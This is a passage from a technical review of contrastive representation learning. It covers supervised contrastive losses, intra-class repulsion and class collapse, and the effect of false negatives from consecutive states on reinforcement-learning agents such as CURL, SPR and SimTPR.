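The ImageNet figure for cross-entropy comes from earlier work, and Khosla and colleagues got 77.6% when they ran it themselves. With a 200-layer network, SupCon scored 81.4% and cross-entropy 80.9%. Because SupCon processes two crops of every image, they also tried cross-entropy with a doubled batch (77.5%) and with up to 1,400 epochs of training (77.0%), but neither matched SupCon. SupCon's advantage is therefore small, but extra computation does not explain it.

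SupCon beats SimCLR by 8.5 points on ImageNet, but the information in the labels could account for nearly all of that lead. As in Huynh and colleagues' test with true labels, the network also learns which images belong together. Training with cross-entropy uses the same information without pairs, and it comes within half a point of SupCon. SupCon's lead over SimCLR therefore doesn't measure the harm that false negatives do.

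However, labels don't guarantee a gain. The older N-pairs loss uses one other image of the anchor's class as the positive and leaves the rest of the class among the negatives. In Khosla and colleagues' setup, it reached 57.4% accuracy on ImageNet, well below SimCLR, which uses no labels. They attribute the low accuracy to several differences, including fewer positives, a higher temperature and the lack of a second crop, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of same-class negatives.

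*Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* (Jeong, Sohn and Lee, 2026) reports a more closely controlled comparison. Its networks had two outputs, one trained with a form of cross-entropy and the other with a contrastive loss, so they learned from the labels whichever contrastive loss was used. On ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 images per class, accuracy was 55.2% with SimCLR's loss and 55.8% with SupCon. When the networks were frozen and tested on 11 other datasets, their mean accuracies were 68.5% and 68.6%, respectively. Turning same-class negatives into positives thus adds little accuracy once the network has the labels from another source. But same-class negatives are rare with 1,000 classes, and the difference might be larger with ten.

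### Same-class samples in the denominator

SupCon still causes some repulsion between samples of one class, as Feeney and Hughes (2023) point out in *SINCERE*. Each term of the loss has one sample from the anchor's class as its positive. The other samples from that class appear only in the denominator, like the negatives, so lowering their similarity to the anchor lowers that term. Feeney and Hughes call this intra-class repulsion and argue that it gets worse as more samples in the batch share a label.

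Their alternative, the SINCERE loss, keeps only the current partner and the set N of crops with other labels in the denominator:

ℓ = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} log [ exp(sₚ/τ) / (exp(sₚ/τ) + Σ_{n∈N} exp(sₙ/τ)) ]

The loss is derived from the task of picking out one sample of a target class from a set of noise samples. A sample known to belong to the target class cannot count as noise, so it should not appear in the denominator of another partner's term.

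The argument about single terms is correct, but training follows their average, in which every partner also takes a turn as the positive. To see the combined effect, split the logarithm in SupCon's loss:

ℓ = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} sₚ/τ + log Σ_{a∈A} exp(sₐ/τ)

Let qₐ be the softmax share of crop a among all crops in A. Differentiating gives

∂ℓ/∂sₚ = (qₚ − 1/|P|)/τ for a partner and ∂ℓ/∂sₙ = qₙ/τ for a negative

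Khosla and colleagues give the same result in vector form. Training lowers the anchor's similarity to a partner only if that partner's share exceeds 1/|P|. Whenever the batch contains other classes, the partners' shares add up to less than 1, so they cannot all exceed this threshold. Together, the partners always attract the anchor, with a net pull equal to the total push on the negatives.

Suppose an anchor has four partners at cosines 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and the temperature is 0.1. Ignoring other classes, their shares are 0.78, 0.105, 0.105 and 0.014. The threshold is 0.25, so SupCon pushes away only the closest partner. The table also shows the effect of adding 100 negatives at cosine 0.3.

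| Crop | SupCon, partners only | SupCon, with negatives | SINCERE, with negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner at 0.9 | Push of 5.26 | Push of 4.01 | Pull of 0.50 |
| Each partner at 0.7 | Pull of 1.45 | Pull of 1.62 | Pull of 1.62 |
| Partner at 0.5 | Pull of 2.36 | Pull of 2.38 | Pull of 2.33 |
| All negatives together | – | Push of 1.61 | Push of 6.06 |

SupCon and SINCERE act almost identically on the more distant partners. SupCon pushes the closest partner away, while SINCERE pulls it slightly closer. SINCERE also pushes the negatives away nearly four times as hard as SupCon does.

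SupCon's intra-class repulsion therefore evens out the similarities within a class rather than scattering its samples. If all partners are equally similar to the anchor, none exceeds the threshold, regardless of how many there are. A larger class lowers the threshold, but it also divides the softmax probability among more partners, so the repulsion gets worse only if the similarities are uneven.

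Avoiding intra-class repulsion is also not enough to make a good loss. Khosla and colleagues tested a version of SupCon that averages over the partners inside the logarithm. Its gradient never pushes a partner away, but it reached only 67.4% on ImageNet, against 78.7% for the standard version. This version pulls hardest on the partners that are already closest. In the example, the partner at 0.9 would get 78% of the pull and the partner at 0.5 only 1.4%, although the distant partner is the one that needs to move.

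### Margins, accuracy and transfer

Feeney and Hughes compared SupCon and SINCERE on four datasets, one of which, CIFAR-2, contains only the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they found the most similar training image of the same class and the most similar one of another class. The margin is the difference between the median cosine similarities of these two groups.

| Loss | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
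|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 0.410 | 0.270 | 0.438 | 0.026 |
| SINCERE | 0.972 | 0.854 | 0.454 | 0.154 |

On CIFAR-10, the nearest same-class images had cosines close to 1 under both losses, but the nearest images of other classes typically had cosines of 0.7 to 0.85 with SupCon and 0 to 0.25 with SINCERE. This fits the weaker push on negatives in the worked example. Once a class has gathered at one point, an anchor's partners make up most of SupCon's denominator, so the negatives have only a small share. The effect should be strongest with few classes, where each anchor has many partners, and the gap between the losses is largest on CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10. But Feeney and Hughes tuned the temperature separately for each loss, which can also change the cosines.

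The SINCERE paper cites the final training loss as further evidence of intra-class repulsion. On ImageNet-100 it was 2.35 for SupCon and 0.11 for SINCERE. Most of this difference is a constant unrelated to how well the classes separate. If all of an anchor's |P| partners coincide and the negatives contribute nothing, each partner has a softmax probability of 1/|P|, and SupCon's loss is log |P|. With 512 images per batch and two crops of each, an anchor has about 11 partners, so the constant is about log 11, or 2.4.

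The wider margins did not improve classification on the original datasets. Linear evaluation gave 95.93% for SINCERE and 95.78% for SupCon on CIFAR-10, and 75.86% and 75.96% on CIFAR-100. Neither difference was statistically significant. The losses did differ in transfer, which Feeney and Hughes tested by freezing networks trained on ImageNet-100 and fitting linear classifiers on six other datasets. They also tested ε-SupInfoNCE, an earlier loss that equals SINCERE when its margin setting ε is zero, and tuned ε over three positive values.

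| Dataset | SupCon | ε-SupInfoNCE | SINCERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 53.91% | 57.00% | 55.77% |
| Textures | 50.73% | 55.00% | 51.41% |
| Aircraft | 38.60% | 42.62% | 44.88% |
| Food | 62.91% | 64.07% | 64.32% |
| Flowers | 64.96% | 66.17% | 68.08% |
| Cars | 46.14% | 51.74% | 53.04% |

SINCERE beat SupCon on all six, by 0.7 to 6.9 points. ε-SupInfoNCE, which also leaves the other partners out of the denominator, beat SupCon on all six too. These consistent gains make it likely that including the other partners in the denominator harms transfer. However, the experiment used images of only 32 × 32 pixels, and the significance tests resampled the test images, so they don't capture variation between training runs. The results also don't show whether the benefit comes from less repulsion within classes or more repulsion between them.

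### When a class becomes a single point

With ideal training, intra-class repulsion would disappear even from SupCon. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the loss is lowest only when all samples of a class share one embedding and the class points form a regular simplex, the evenly spaced arrangement that InfoNCE favours for individual images. This state, called class collapse, differs from complete collapse because the classes remain far apart. The proof assumes that classes are equally common, that the encoder can produce any arrangement, and that the number of classes is at most one more than the number of embedding dimensions.

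Cross-entropy has the same optimum if the length of the embeddings is limited, so class collapse isn't unique to contrastive training. When Graf and colleagues trained 18-layer networks, SupCon came closer to collapse than cross-entropy did, gathering the training images more tightly around their class means. Its test error was also lower, at 5.7% against 6.3% on CIFAR-10 and 24.9% against 27.0% on CIFAR-100, so tight classes evidently don't harm prediction of the labels used in training.

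Class collapse is a problem when a later task depends on differences within a class. If all cats share one embedding, no classifier can recover their breed from it. *Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) studies this case by training on broad classes and then testing whether a simple classifier can distinguish two subclasses. The paper counts an answer as correct only if the classifier gives the right subclass at least γ times the probability of the wrong one, where γ is greater than 1. Identical embeddings give both subclasses equal probabilities, so every answer fails. The paper proves that if the classes collapse, SupCon's error approaches this worst case as the data grow.

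Their remedy deliberately adds repulsion within each class. Most of the loss is a weighted sum,

L = (1 − α) L_sup + α L_within

where L_sup resembles SupCon but, like SINCERE, leaves the other partners out of the denominator. L_within is an InfoNCE loss inside one class, with another crop of the same image as the positive and the other images of the class as negatives. For two classes and a simple family of arrangements, Chen, Fu and colleagues prove that some spread gives a lower loss than either class collapse or an even spread that ignores the classes. This holds when α lies between 2/3 and an upper limit that depends on the temperature and the number of dimensions. On CIFAR-10, they likewise saw collapsed classes at low α, spread over a narrow range, and classes dissolving into one another at high α.

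Spread alone doesn't preserve subclasses. Swapping the embeddings of two cats of different breeds changes neither the spread of the class nor the loss, unless the encoder or the augmentation favours one arrangement. Chen, Fu and colleagues show two arrangements that are both spread out but differ by 35.4 points in subclass accuracy. They therefore also train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and append its compressed code to the embedding. The full method beat SupCon on subclasses by an average of 11.1 points across five datasets. Some of this gain must come from the extra detail in the autoencoder's code rather than from repulsion.

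Feeney and Hughes improved transfer by removing intra-class repulsion and Chen, Fu and colleagues by adding it, but the two kinds of repulsion have different effects. SupCon pushes the anchor away from its closest partner and pulls it towards the most distant one, which tends to make two tabbies no more similar than a tabby and a Persian. L_within doesn't pull different images together, so the tabbies can stay closer to each other than to the Persian if the encoder processes them similarly.

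Real networks do not reach full class collapse, and SupCon often transfers well. Khosla and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on 12 datasets and got nearly equal means of 84.3% with SupCon, 84.7% with cross-entropy and 84.8% with SimCLR. Frozen networks are a stricter test, because fine-tuning can restore lost detail. *Transferability of Representations Learned Using Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Tan, Tan and Yeo, 2023) tested frozen networks trained on DomainNet, a set of photographs, sketches, paintings and other images of 345 kinds of objects. SupCon beat cross-entropy on all seven datasets tested, with a mean of 68.2% against 62.2%. Its lead was largest on aircraft models (36.5% against 27.0%), a task that depends on fine detail. SupCon's ideal optimum is therefore a poor predictor of how much detail a trained network retains.

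Training settings can also change the optimum. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives formulas for the within-class variance at the optimum and uses them to recommend settings that keep this variance above zero. The variance measured in trained networks matched the formulas.

### Classes of unequal size

When some classes are more common than others, each class can still collapse to a point, but the points are no longer evenly spaced in a regular simplex. In *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (2026), ten classes with sizes in the proportions 1 to 10 each collapsed under SupCon, and the cosine between two classes depended on their sizes. A softer version, which gives pairs from different classes a small weight instead of SupCon's zero, restored the simplex at a suitable temperature.

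Common classes appear in more pairs, so separating them from other classes lowers the loss more than separating two rare classes does. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* tested this with 1,500 images of one CIFAR-10 class and 750 of each of two others. If the three classes formed a simplex, the cosine between each pair would be −0.5. The cosine between the two smaller classes was −0.05 or −0.21, depending on whether negatives could share the anchor's class, and both classes were further from the large class than from each other.

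With 2,700, 150 and 150 images, the two small classes merged into one point opposite the large class. The paper proves that small classes of equal size must merge at the optimum if a single large class makes up at least 94.4% of the data and negatives come only from other classes. If negatives can come from any class, 92.9% is enough. The large class made up only 90% of the data in the experiment, so merging can also happen below these thresholds. Repulsion between samples with different labels therefore doesn't guarantee that their classes stay apart.

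Jeong and colleagues attribute the problem to SupCon averaging its loss over anchor samples, which gives a class with 1,000 images 100 times the weight of a class with ten. An earlier correction, the balanced contrastive loss, gives all classes equal weight in each anchor's denominator but still averages over samples. Jeong and colleagues prove that this correction isn't enough to make the simplex optimal, contrary to what its designers had argued. Their own loss averages first within each class and then across classes, which makes the simplex optimal if every batch contains all classes and the embedding has enough dimensions.

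On ImageNet-LT, the new averaging raised accuracy to 56.6%, from 55.8% with SupCon and 56.0% with the balanced loss. For classes with fewer than 20 images, accuracy rose from 36.1% with SupCon to 37.5%. Rare classes were still much more spread out than common ones, with a variance of 0.339 against 0.196. Under SupCon, the variances were 0.357 and 0.189. The new averaging also raised accuracy from 71.3% to 72.2% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. A simplex was impossible there because the dataset has 8,142 classes and the embedding has only 1,024 dimensions, so the gain must come from the more equal weighting.

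## Why might batches of consecutive states make the problem worse in reinforcement learning?

An agent's experience has no class labels, so the most likely false negatives in reinforcement learning are states close together in time. Two consecutive camera images from one trajectory usually show almost the same scene. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* that repulsion can do more harm in reinforcement learning because a batch generally consists of consecutive, related states. "Generally" is too strong, because whether neighbouring states appear in the same batch depends on the sampler, the part of the training code that picks the batch, and some common samplers hardly ever put them together.

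When a batch contains neighbouring states, their inputs can be nearly the same. Agents for Atari games often receive the last four frames as a single input, which shows them how things are moving. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this frame stacking. Two consecutive inputs then share three of their four frames. Neighbours from the same trajectory can still be useful negatives. In Pong, a single step can separate a ball that the paddle will hit from one that it has just missed, and an agent needs to tell these apart. But many steps change nothing that matters to the agent, and the pairs they separate are false negatives.

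### Three ways of forming a batch

Many agents draw each state of a batch independently from the replay buffer, partly to keep the samples uncorrelated. Agents that learn to predict the future need consecutive states, so they draw whole sequences from the buffer. For example, *MInCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains on batches of 50 sequences with 50 states each. Other agents keep no long-term store. PPO, a popular algorithm of this type, collects rollouts with the current policy, trains on them briefly and discards them.

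In a batch of 50 sequences of 50 states, an anchor in the middle of its sequence has ten negatives within five steps, five before it and five after. If a sampler instead drew 2,500 states independently from a buffer of 100,000, each of the other 2,499 draws would have a 10/100,000 chance of being one of those ten states. The anchor would then have about 0.25 such negatives on average, and 78% of anchors would have none.

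| Batch | Negatives within five steps of a typical anchor |
|---|---|
| 2,500 independent draws from 100,000 stored states | 0.25 |
| 50 sequences of 50 states | 10 |
| One unbroken rollout of 2,500 states | 10 |
| 64 random states from a rollout of 2,048 | 0.3 |

Shuffling a fresh rollout removes most of the immediate neighbours from the batch (bottom row), but all 64 states still come from the same short period of play under the same policy. The batch may therefore cover only a small part of the environment, which matters for methods that rely on batch statistics.

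Independent draws can also put neighbours in the same batch. Early in training the buffer is nearly empty, and 2,500 draws from 5,000 states would give each anchor about five negatives within five steps of it. Some agents also use prioritised replay, which picks a state more often if the agent's value estimate for it was badly wrong. If such errors cluster in time, neighbours will share a batch more often than calculated.

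### How hard InfoNCE pushes neighbours

Ten neighbours make up only 0.4% of 2,499 negatives, a smaller proportion of false negatives than in a dataset with 100 equal classes, but they matter because they are so close to the anchor. Suppose they have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the anchor and the other 2,489 negatives have a similarity of 0. The neighbours then receive 92% of the anchor's repulsion at a temperature of 0.1, and 0.9% at a temperature of 1. With independent draws, most anchors have no close neighbour in the batch. If an anchor does happen to have one, that neighbour receives 54% of the repulsion at the lower temperature.

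Echchahed and Castro describe temporal contrastive learning as treating nearby time steps as positives and distant ones as negatives. In practice, this may keep only the pairs selected as positives from being pushed apart. For comparison, Lee and colleagues (2023) retrained ATC, a temporal method that pairs each state with the one three steps later, using batches of 64 sequences of ten states. If the rest of the batch serves as negatives, as is usual with InfoNCE, the loss pulls in the state three steps ahead and pushes away those two and four steps ahead, even though all three probably resemble the anchor about equally.

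### Correlated negatives

Consecutive states also make poor negatives for states elsewhere in the batch. If an anchor's embedding is already far from that of one image of an empty corridor, 49 more images of the same corridor add little training signal. *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (Ochieng, 2025) describes negatives as redundant when the embeddings of a batch occupy too narrow a region.

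Ochieng derives upper and lower bounds on the size of the InfoNCE gradient. One term in the upper bound is proportional to 1/N for N independent negatives. If the negatives are correlated, this term grows, and Ochieng replaces 1/N with the squared length of the negatives' mean embedding. For a batch of S sequences with T states each, this length is easy to estimate. Let ρ be the average cosine between different states of one sequence, and suppose that states from different sequences have an average cosine of 0. The squared length of the batch mean is then

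(1 + (T − 1)ρ) / (ST)

With 50 sequences of 50 states and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.0102, compared with 0.0004 for independent states. By this measure, the 2,500 states are equivalent to about 98 independent ones. They would be equivalent to exactly 50 if all states within each sequence had the same embedding.

Ochieng's experiments suggest that such redundancy slows training. On ImageNet-100, a sampler that built each batch from dissimilar images reached 67.5% accuracy in about 15% less time than random sampling, with no loss of final accuracy. Training was fastest when the embeddings were moderately spread out, so more diversity did not always help. The effect could be larger in reinforcement learning, because random batches of photographs are already far more varied than 50 stretches of a video game, but the experiments used only images and synthetic data.

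### Neighbours that always share a batch

If batches are fixed, the contrastive loss separates only samples that share a batch. Shuffling normally prevents this problem, but sampling sequences of consecutive states removes part of that protection. If a batch includes a state as part of a random sequence of 50, it also includes the next state 98% of the time. It includes a given state from a distant part of the buffer of 100,000 only about 2.5% of the time. The loss therefore pushes the neighbours apart about 40 times as often as it pushes either of them away from a given distant state.

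Batches of consecutive states resemble the fixed batches that Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) analysed, where pairs within a batch end up further apart than pairs from different batches. This comparison is an inference, because their theorem assumes that two samples share a batch either always or never. In sampled sequences, neighbouring states almost always share a batch and distant states occasionally do.

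The theorem also suggests that the effect on a fully trained encoder would be small in large batches. For batches of 2,500, the average difference in cosine between the two kinds of pairs is only 0.0004. Frequent pushes could matter more in ordinary training, which stops long before the optimum. But each push separates neighbouring states less than it would separate unrelated ones, because a network tends to give similar inputs similar outputs. It is hard to predict which of these effects is stronger.

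### Batch statistics in a narrow batch

Batch normalisation can also separate neighbouring states, but only if all the values in the batch are close together. If four consecutive states have the values 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 in one coordinate of a layer's output, their standard deviation is 0.011, so normalisation puts adjacent values about 0.89 apart. If the first two states are instead in a batch with two others whose values are 5 and 9, the standard deviation is 3.3, and normalisation puts the first two only 0.003 apart.

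The narrow batch thus enlarges the difference between the two states about 300 times as much as the varied batch does. If that difference comes from a flickering pixel, the next layer receives the flicker at the same scale as a real change of scene in another batch.

VICReg's variance penalty, which applies when the standard deviation is below 1, has a similar effect. For the four consecutive states, the penalty starts close to its maximum and pushes the values apart until adjacent ones differ by about 0.89. In the batch with 5 and 9, the standard deviation is already above 1, so the penalty is zero and does not separate the neighbours.

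Most batches of sequences are more varied than this. The variance of a batch is the variance within its sequences plus the variance between the sequences' means. If the standard deviation is 0.01 within each of 50 sequences and 1 between their means, the standard deviation of the batch is almost exactly 1. Batch normalisation then leaves neighbours about 0.01 apart, and the variance penalty does not apply. These two methods would force neighbours far apart only if the batch came from one short rollout or a few similar ones. At a low temperature, however, InfoNCE pushes hard on close neighbours even if the rest of the batch is varied.

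The experiment of Kenneweg and colleagues on Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, used a variance penalty together with PPO, which trains on fresh rollouts. Their encoder turned three consecutive frames into a 64-dimensional embedding and learned to predict the embedding of the three frames that began one step later. The input and the target therefore shared two frames. To prevent collapse, they added the loss

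L_reg = −min(1, (1/d) Σⱼ Var(zʲ))

where Var(zʲ) is the variance of dimension j over the batch and d = 64. Unlike VICReg's penalty, this one averages over the dimensions before applying the limit. A single dimension with a variance of 64 would satisfy it even if the other 63 were constant, so it rules out complete collapse but not dimensional collapse.

The penalty stopped the collapse, but the agent learned much more slowly than one whose decision-making networks also trained the encoder. The simplest explanation is that the faster agent's encoder also learned from the reward, though repulsion between neighbouring states and dimensional collapse might each explain part of the delay. The experiment does not show how much the penalty separates similar states.

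### A cheetah that barely moves

Sun and colleagues give an example of false negatives in sampled sequences. In one of their tasks, an agent has to make a simulated cheetah run. The agent's policy is random at the start of training, and the cheetah may stay in the same posture for several steps. InfoNCE would treat the images from these steps as negatives of one another, although they all show the same state. Sun and colleagues argue that this adds noise to the gradient, especially early in training.

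Exact duplicates do not push the anchor away from its positive, but they weaken its repulsion from unrelated states. Suppose the cheetah stands still for ten steps and the encoder gives all ten images the same embedding as the positive. The pull towards the positive then cancels the push from the nine duplicates. However, the duplicates still take up softmax probability. If the batch also holds 2,490 unrelated states at a cosine of 0, the duplicates reduce the unrelated states' combined share from 10% to 1% at a temperature of 0.1, so the anchor hardly moves away from those states.

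The greater danger comes from images that differ in something irrelevant. Many of the tasks in *MInCo* show a robot in front of a moving video. If the robot stands still while the video plays, only the background distinguishes one image from the next. The encoder could then lower the InfoNCE loss by recording the background, which the agent should ignore. This follows from the form of the loss, but *MInCo* does not test it.

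Their method, also called MInCo, uses no negatives. It builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined trajectories. Dreamer keeps its embeddings informative by reconstructing the camera image from them. MInCo replaces the reconstruction with SimSiam's loss, which pulls together two shifted versions of the same image. The table gives the final scores on six tasks with video backgrounds. RePo, an earlier agent, has no separate loss for images and learns its representation from rewards and dynamics.

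| Task | Dreamer | RePo | MInCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker stand | 493 | 894 | 964 |
| Walker walk | 588 | 891 | 957 |
| Walker run | 171 | 470 | 601 |
| Cheetah run | 100 | 587 | 736 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 156 | 653 | 803 |
| Hopper stand | 24 | 670 | 854 |

MInCo scored highest on all six tasks. With plain backgrounds, the three agents' scores were much closer. On the cheetah task, for instance, Dreamer scored 746, MInCo 825 and RePo about 840.

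None of this measures the harm done by false negatives, because Sun and colleagues didn't train a version of MInCo with InfoNCE, and Dreamer and RePo have no negative pairs either. Unlike those two, MInCo also gradually increases the weight of the loss for predicting the next state and learns to infer which action led from one image to the next. Agents without the gradual weighting did much worse, and adding it to Dreamer clearly improved performance. Removing SimSiam's loss from MInCo lowered performance and adding it to RePo raised it, which suggests that a loss on the images helps, but not that it helps because it lacks negatives.

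Sun and colleagues themselves attribute most of the benefit to something else, which they call information conflict. Reconstruction trains an embedding to contain everything in the image, while the loss for predicting the next state trains it to leave out whatever the previous state and action don't predict, such as a moving background. According to their analysis, InfoNCE conflicts with prediction in the same way. An agent with InfoNCE might therefore do badly on these tasks even if its batches contained no similar states.

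### Contrastive losses on Atari

Direct comparisons of contrastive and negative-free losses in reinforcement learning go back to *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020), which tested agents on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits agents to 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play. Scores are human-normalised, with 0 corresponding to random play and 1 to an expert human player.

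Their agent, SPR, adds a prediction task to Rainbow, an algorithm that learns how much reward each action will bring. SPR uses the current state and the actions taken to predict the embeddings of the next five states. Like BYOL, it uses a predictor and a separate target encoder but no negative pairs. Schwarzer and colleagues compared it with contrastive alternatives that used the same code, image augmentation and Rainbow settings.

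| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| Rainbow with augmentation, no added task | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| Contrast between two views of one state | 0.379 | 0.200 |
| Contrast with the next state as positive | 0.473 | 0.231 |
| Contrast with predictions up to five steps ahead | 0.506 | 0.172 |
| SPR plus a uniformity loss | 0.422 | 0.176 |

Repulsion evidently did little to help these agents. The contrastive versions scored well below SPR, and all of them had a lower median than Rainbow without any added task. In the last row, adding Wang and Isola's uniformity loss to SPR's own loss reduced the mean score by 40%.

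Whether consecutive states were to blame is less clear. In the version with five-step predictions, the negatives for each target state were the embeddings of all the other states, including those from the same short sequence. If neighbouring states cause the harm, this version should perform worst. It had the lowest median of all the versions, but the highest mean of the three contrastive ones. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that only a handful of games usually determine the median, which makes it unreliable. The version that compared two views of one state had the lowest mean, even though it did not use future states.

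Other differences could also explain the gap. The agents trained on batches of 32, which is small for a contrastive loss. The temperature of 0.1 and the weight of the uniformity loss came from work on images and may not suit Atari. Schwarzer and colleagues also never compared a contrastive loss on sequences with the same loss on independent states, a comparison that would isolate the effect of neighbours.

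Çağatan and Akgün (2024), in *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss*, found that SPR also benefited from two adjustments in its code that its description left out. One ignores the prediction loss at the end of an episode, and the other gives more weight to states for which the agent's estimate of future reward was badly wrong. Removing both lowered SPR's score by 18%, measured by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. If the contrastive versions lacked these adjustments, part of their deficit would not be due to negatives.

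Schwarzer and colleagues also trained SPR without the stop-gradient, which let the encoder make its own targets easier to predict. They attribute the resulting drop in performance to collapse. This version still had a mean score of 0.515 and a median of 0.278, slightly better than the contrastive loss with five-step predictions on the mean and much better on the median. Rainbow's own loss probably kept the encoder informative enough to play. On this benchmark, then, preventing collapse mattered less than it does in image recognition, where a collapsed encoder is useless.

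### CURL and its reassessment

CURL was an early and influential attempt to use contrastive learning in reinforcement learning. It takes the batch the agent has drawn for its ordinary training, randomly crops each stack of frames twice, and applies InfoNCE with the other stacks as negatives. Schwarzer and colleagues listed its published Atari scores as a mean of 0.381 and a median of 0.175. Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), the algorithm it builds on, had a mean of 0.285 and a median of 0.161, so the contrastive loss seemed to help.

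In later evaluations, CURL, which adds a contrastive loss, did worse than DER, which doesn't have one, reversing the earlier result. *BarlowRL* (Cagatan and Akgun, 2023) reports a mean score of 0.261 and a median of 0.092 for CURL, from a re-evaluation with 100 runs, compared with 0.350 and 0.189 for DER.

CURL's remaining benefit seems to have come mostly from the random crops. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that this was suggested by follow-up work on RAD, an agent that uses image augmentation without a contrastive loss. According to Çağatan and Akgün's summary, Li, Shang and colleagues (2023) tested many self-supervised losses alongside reinforcement learning. None gave a significant improvement over augmentation alone when the data and augmentation were the same, and an automated search for the best combination of losses didn't change this.

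Consecutive states can hardly explain CURL's disappointing record, which is sometimes taken as evidence against repulsion between similar states. If CURL draws 512 states independently from a buffer of 100,000, an anchor has on average about 0.05 negatives within five steps of it, or 0.003 with a batch of 32. States from different episodes can also resemble each other, especially in a game that always starts with the same screen. These would be ordinary false negatives, which independent sampling does not prevent.

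### Barlow Twins and VICReg in place of contrast

BarlowRL replaces CURL's contrastive loss with the Barlow Twins loss. It otherwise resembles CURL, using the same kind of random crops and a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Its interquartile mean on Atari 100k was 0.278, compared with 0.113 for CURL and 0.183 for DER.

Cagatan and Akgun suggest that CURL's batches were too small to supply good negatives. This seems more plausible than an explanation based on neighbouring states, since both agents learn from single states rather than sequences. Lee and colleagues (2023) provide some support. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained encoders with both losses on batches of 640 independently drawn states, then trained an agent on top of each frozen encoder. CURL's loss scored 0.247 and that of Barlow Twins 0.224, so Barlow Twins no longer had an advantage. However, the two studies differed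 in many other ways, including the encoder and the data.

Çağatan and Akgün (2024) put the losses of Barlow Twins and VICReg into SPR. On Atari, Barlow Twins came within 5% of the original SPR without its two adjustments, while VICReg was about 11% to 13% behind. On six robot-control tasks, where the adjustments don't apply, VICReg did best with an interquartile mean of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for SPR and 0.66 for Barlow Twins. These results show that decorrelation works about as well as SPR's original loss. They don't show how either compares with contrast, because the study left out contrastive losses, which Schwarzer and colleagues had already found ineffective in SPR.

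SPR draws short sequences of consecutive states, but Çağatan and Akgün calculated one correlation matrix for the current states, another for the states one step later, and so on. Each matrix therefore contained only one state from each sequence, which shows that a sampler can deliver consecutive states without the loss comparing them.

Çağatan and Akgün also tried leaving the final states of episodes out of the batch before computing the loss. With Barlow Twins, the agent's interquartile mean fell from 0.320 to −0.011, slightly worse than random play, while with VICReg it fell only from 0.289 to 0.279. They suspect that the varying batch size disrupted the normalisation inside the Barlow Twins loss. If so, the composition of a batch can matter for reasons unrelated to the similarity of its states.

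### The closest test so far

Lee and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on consecutive states. Their method, SimTPR, learns to predict the next state's embedding from those before it. They trained encoders on 1.5 million stored frames from a weak Atari agent, using batches of 64 sequences of ten states. An anchor in the middle of a sequence is within five steps of all nine other states. They froze each encoder and trained an agent on it for 100,000 steps per game. The table compares ways of preventing collapse. The highest possible rank is 512, and the score is the interquartile mean over 26 games.

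| Safeguard added to prediction | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 0.189 |
| Contrastive loss | 443 | 0.331 |
| Batch normalisation | 305 | 0.068 |
| Decorrelation | 421 | 0.451 |
| Contrastive loss and decorrelation | 472 | 0.342 |
| Batch normalisation and decorrelation | 500 | 0.264 |

The contrastive loss raised both the rank and the score, so repulsion was better than no safeguard. But decorrelation gave a much higher score at a slightly lower rank, and adding the contrastive loss to it lowered the score. Dimensional collapse can't explain the lower scores with the contrastive loss, because those versions used more dimensions than decorrelation alone.

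Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to repulsion between neighbouring states, and they looked for signs of it in the embeddings. With the contrastive loss, the cosine similarity between two states of a trajectory dropped sharply as the number of steps between them grew, while with decorrelation it stayed higher. In a two-dimensional map of four Pong trajectories, the contrastive embeddings were scattered regardless of trajectory, while the decorrelated ones formed a cluster for each. This is good evidence that the contrastive loss separated neighbours more, but it doesn't prove that the separation lowered the score. Clustering by trajectory is also not obviously desirable, since an agent may need to recognise the same situation in two different games.

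Batch normalisation did worst, scoring 0.068, below even the 0.161 of an agent with no pretraining. Lee and colleagues group it with the contrastive loss as a form of repulsion, but they explain its failure differently. The normalised embedding of a state changes with the rest of the batch, so the network that predicts the next state has shifting inputs and targets. With 64 sequences each, the batches were probably too varied for batch normalisation to push neighbours far apart.

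In the comparison with other methods, contrastive and decorrelation losses did about equally well on independently drawn states, with scores of 0.247 for CURL's loss and 0.224 for Barlow Twins. On sequences, decorrelation scored 0.451, far ahead of SimTPR with a contrastive loss (0.331) and ATC (0.353). We would expect this pattern if having neighbouring states in the batch harms contrastive learning but does little harm to decorrelation.

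However, the methods trained on sequences also learned to predict future states, while those trained on independent states did not. Prediction may combine better with decorrelation than with contrastive learning. It also seems to help more than using neighbouring states as negatives hurts, since both contrastive methods trained on sequences beat the one trained on independent states. To separate the effects of prediction and neighbouring negatives, one could train with the same predictive contrastive loss on the same sequences, once with all the other states in the batch as negatives and once with only those from other sequences.

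## When do negatives from the same trajectory help?

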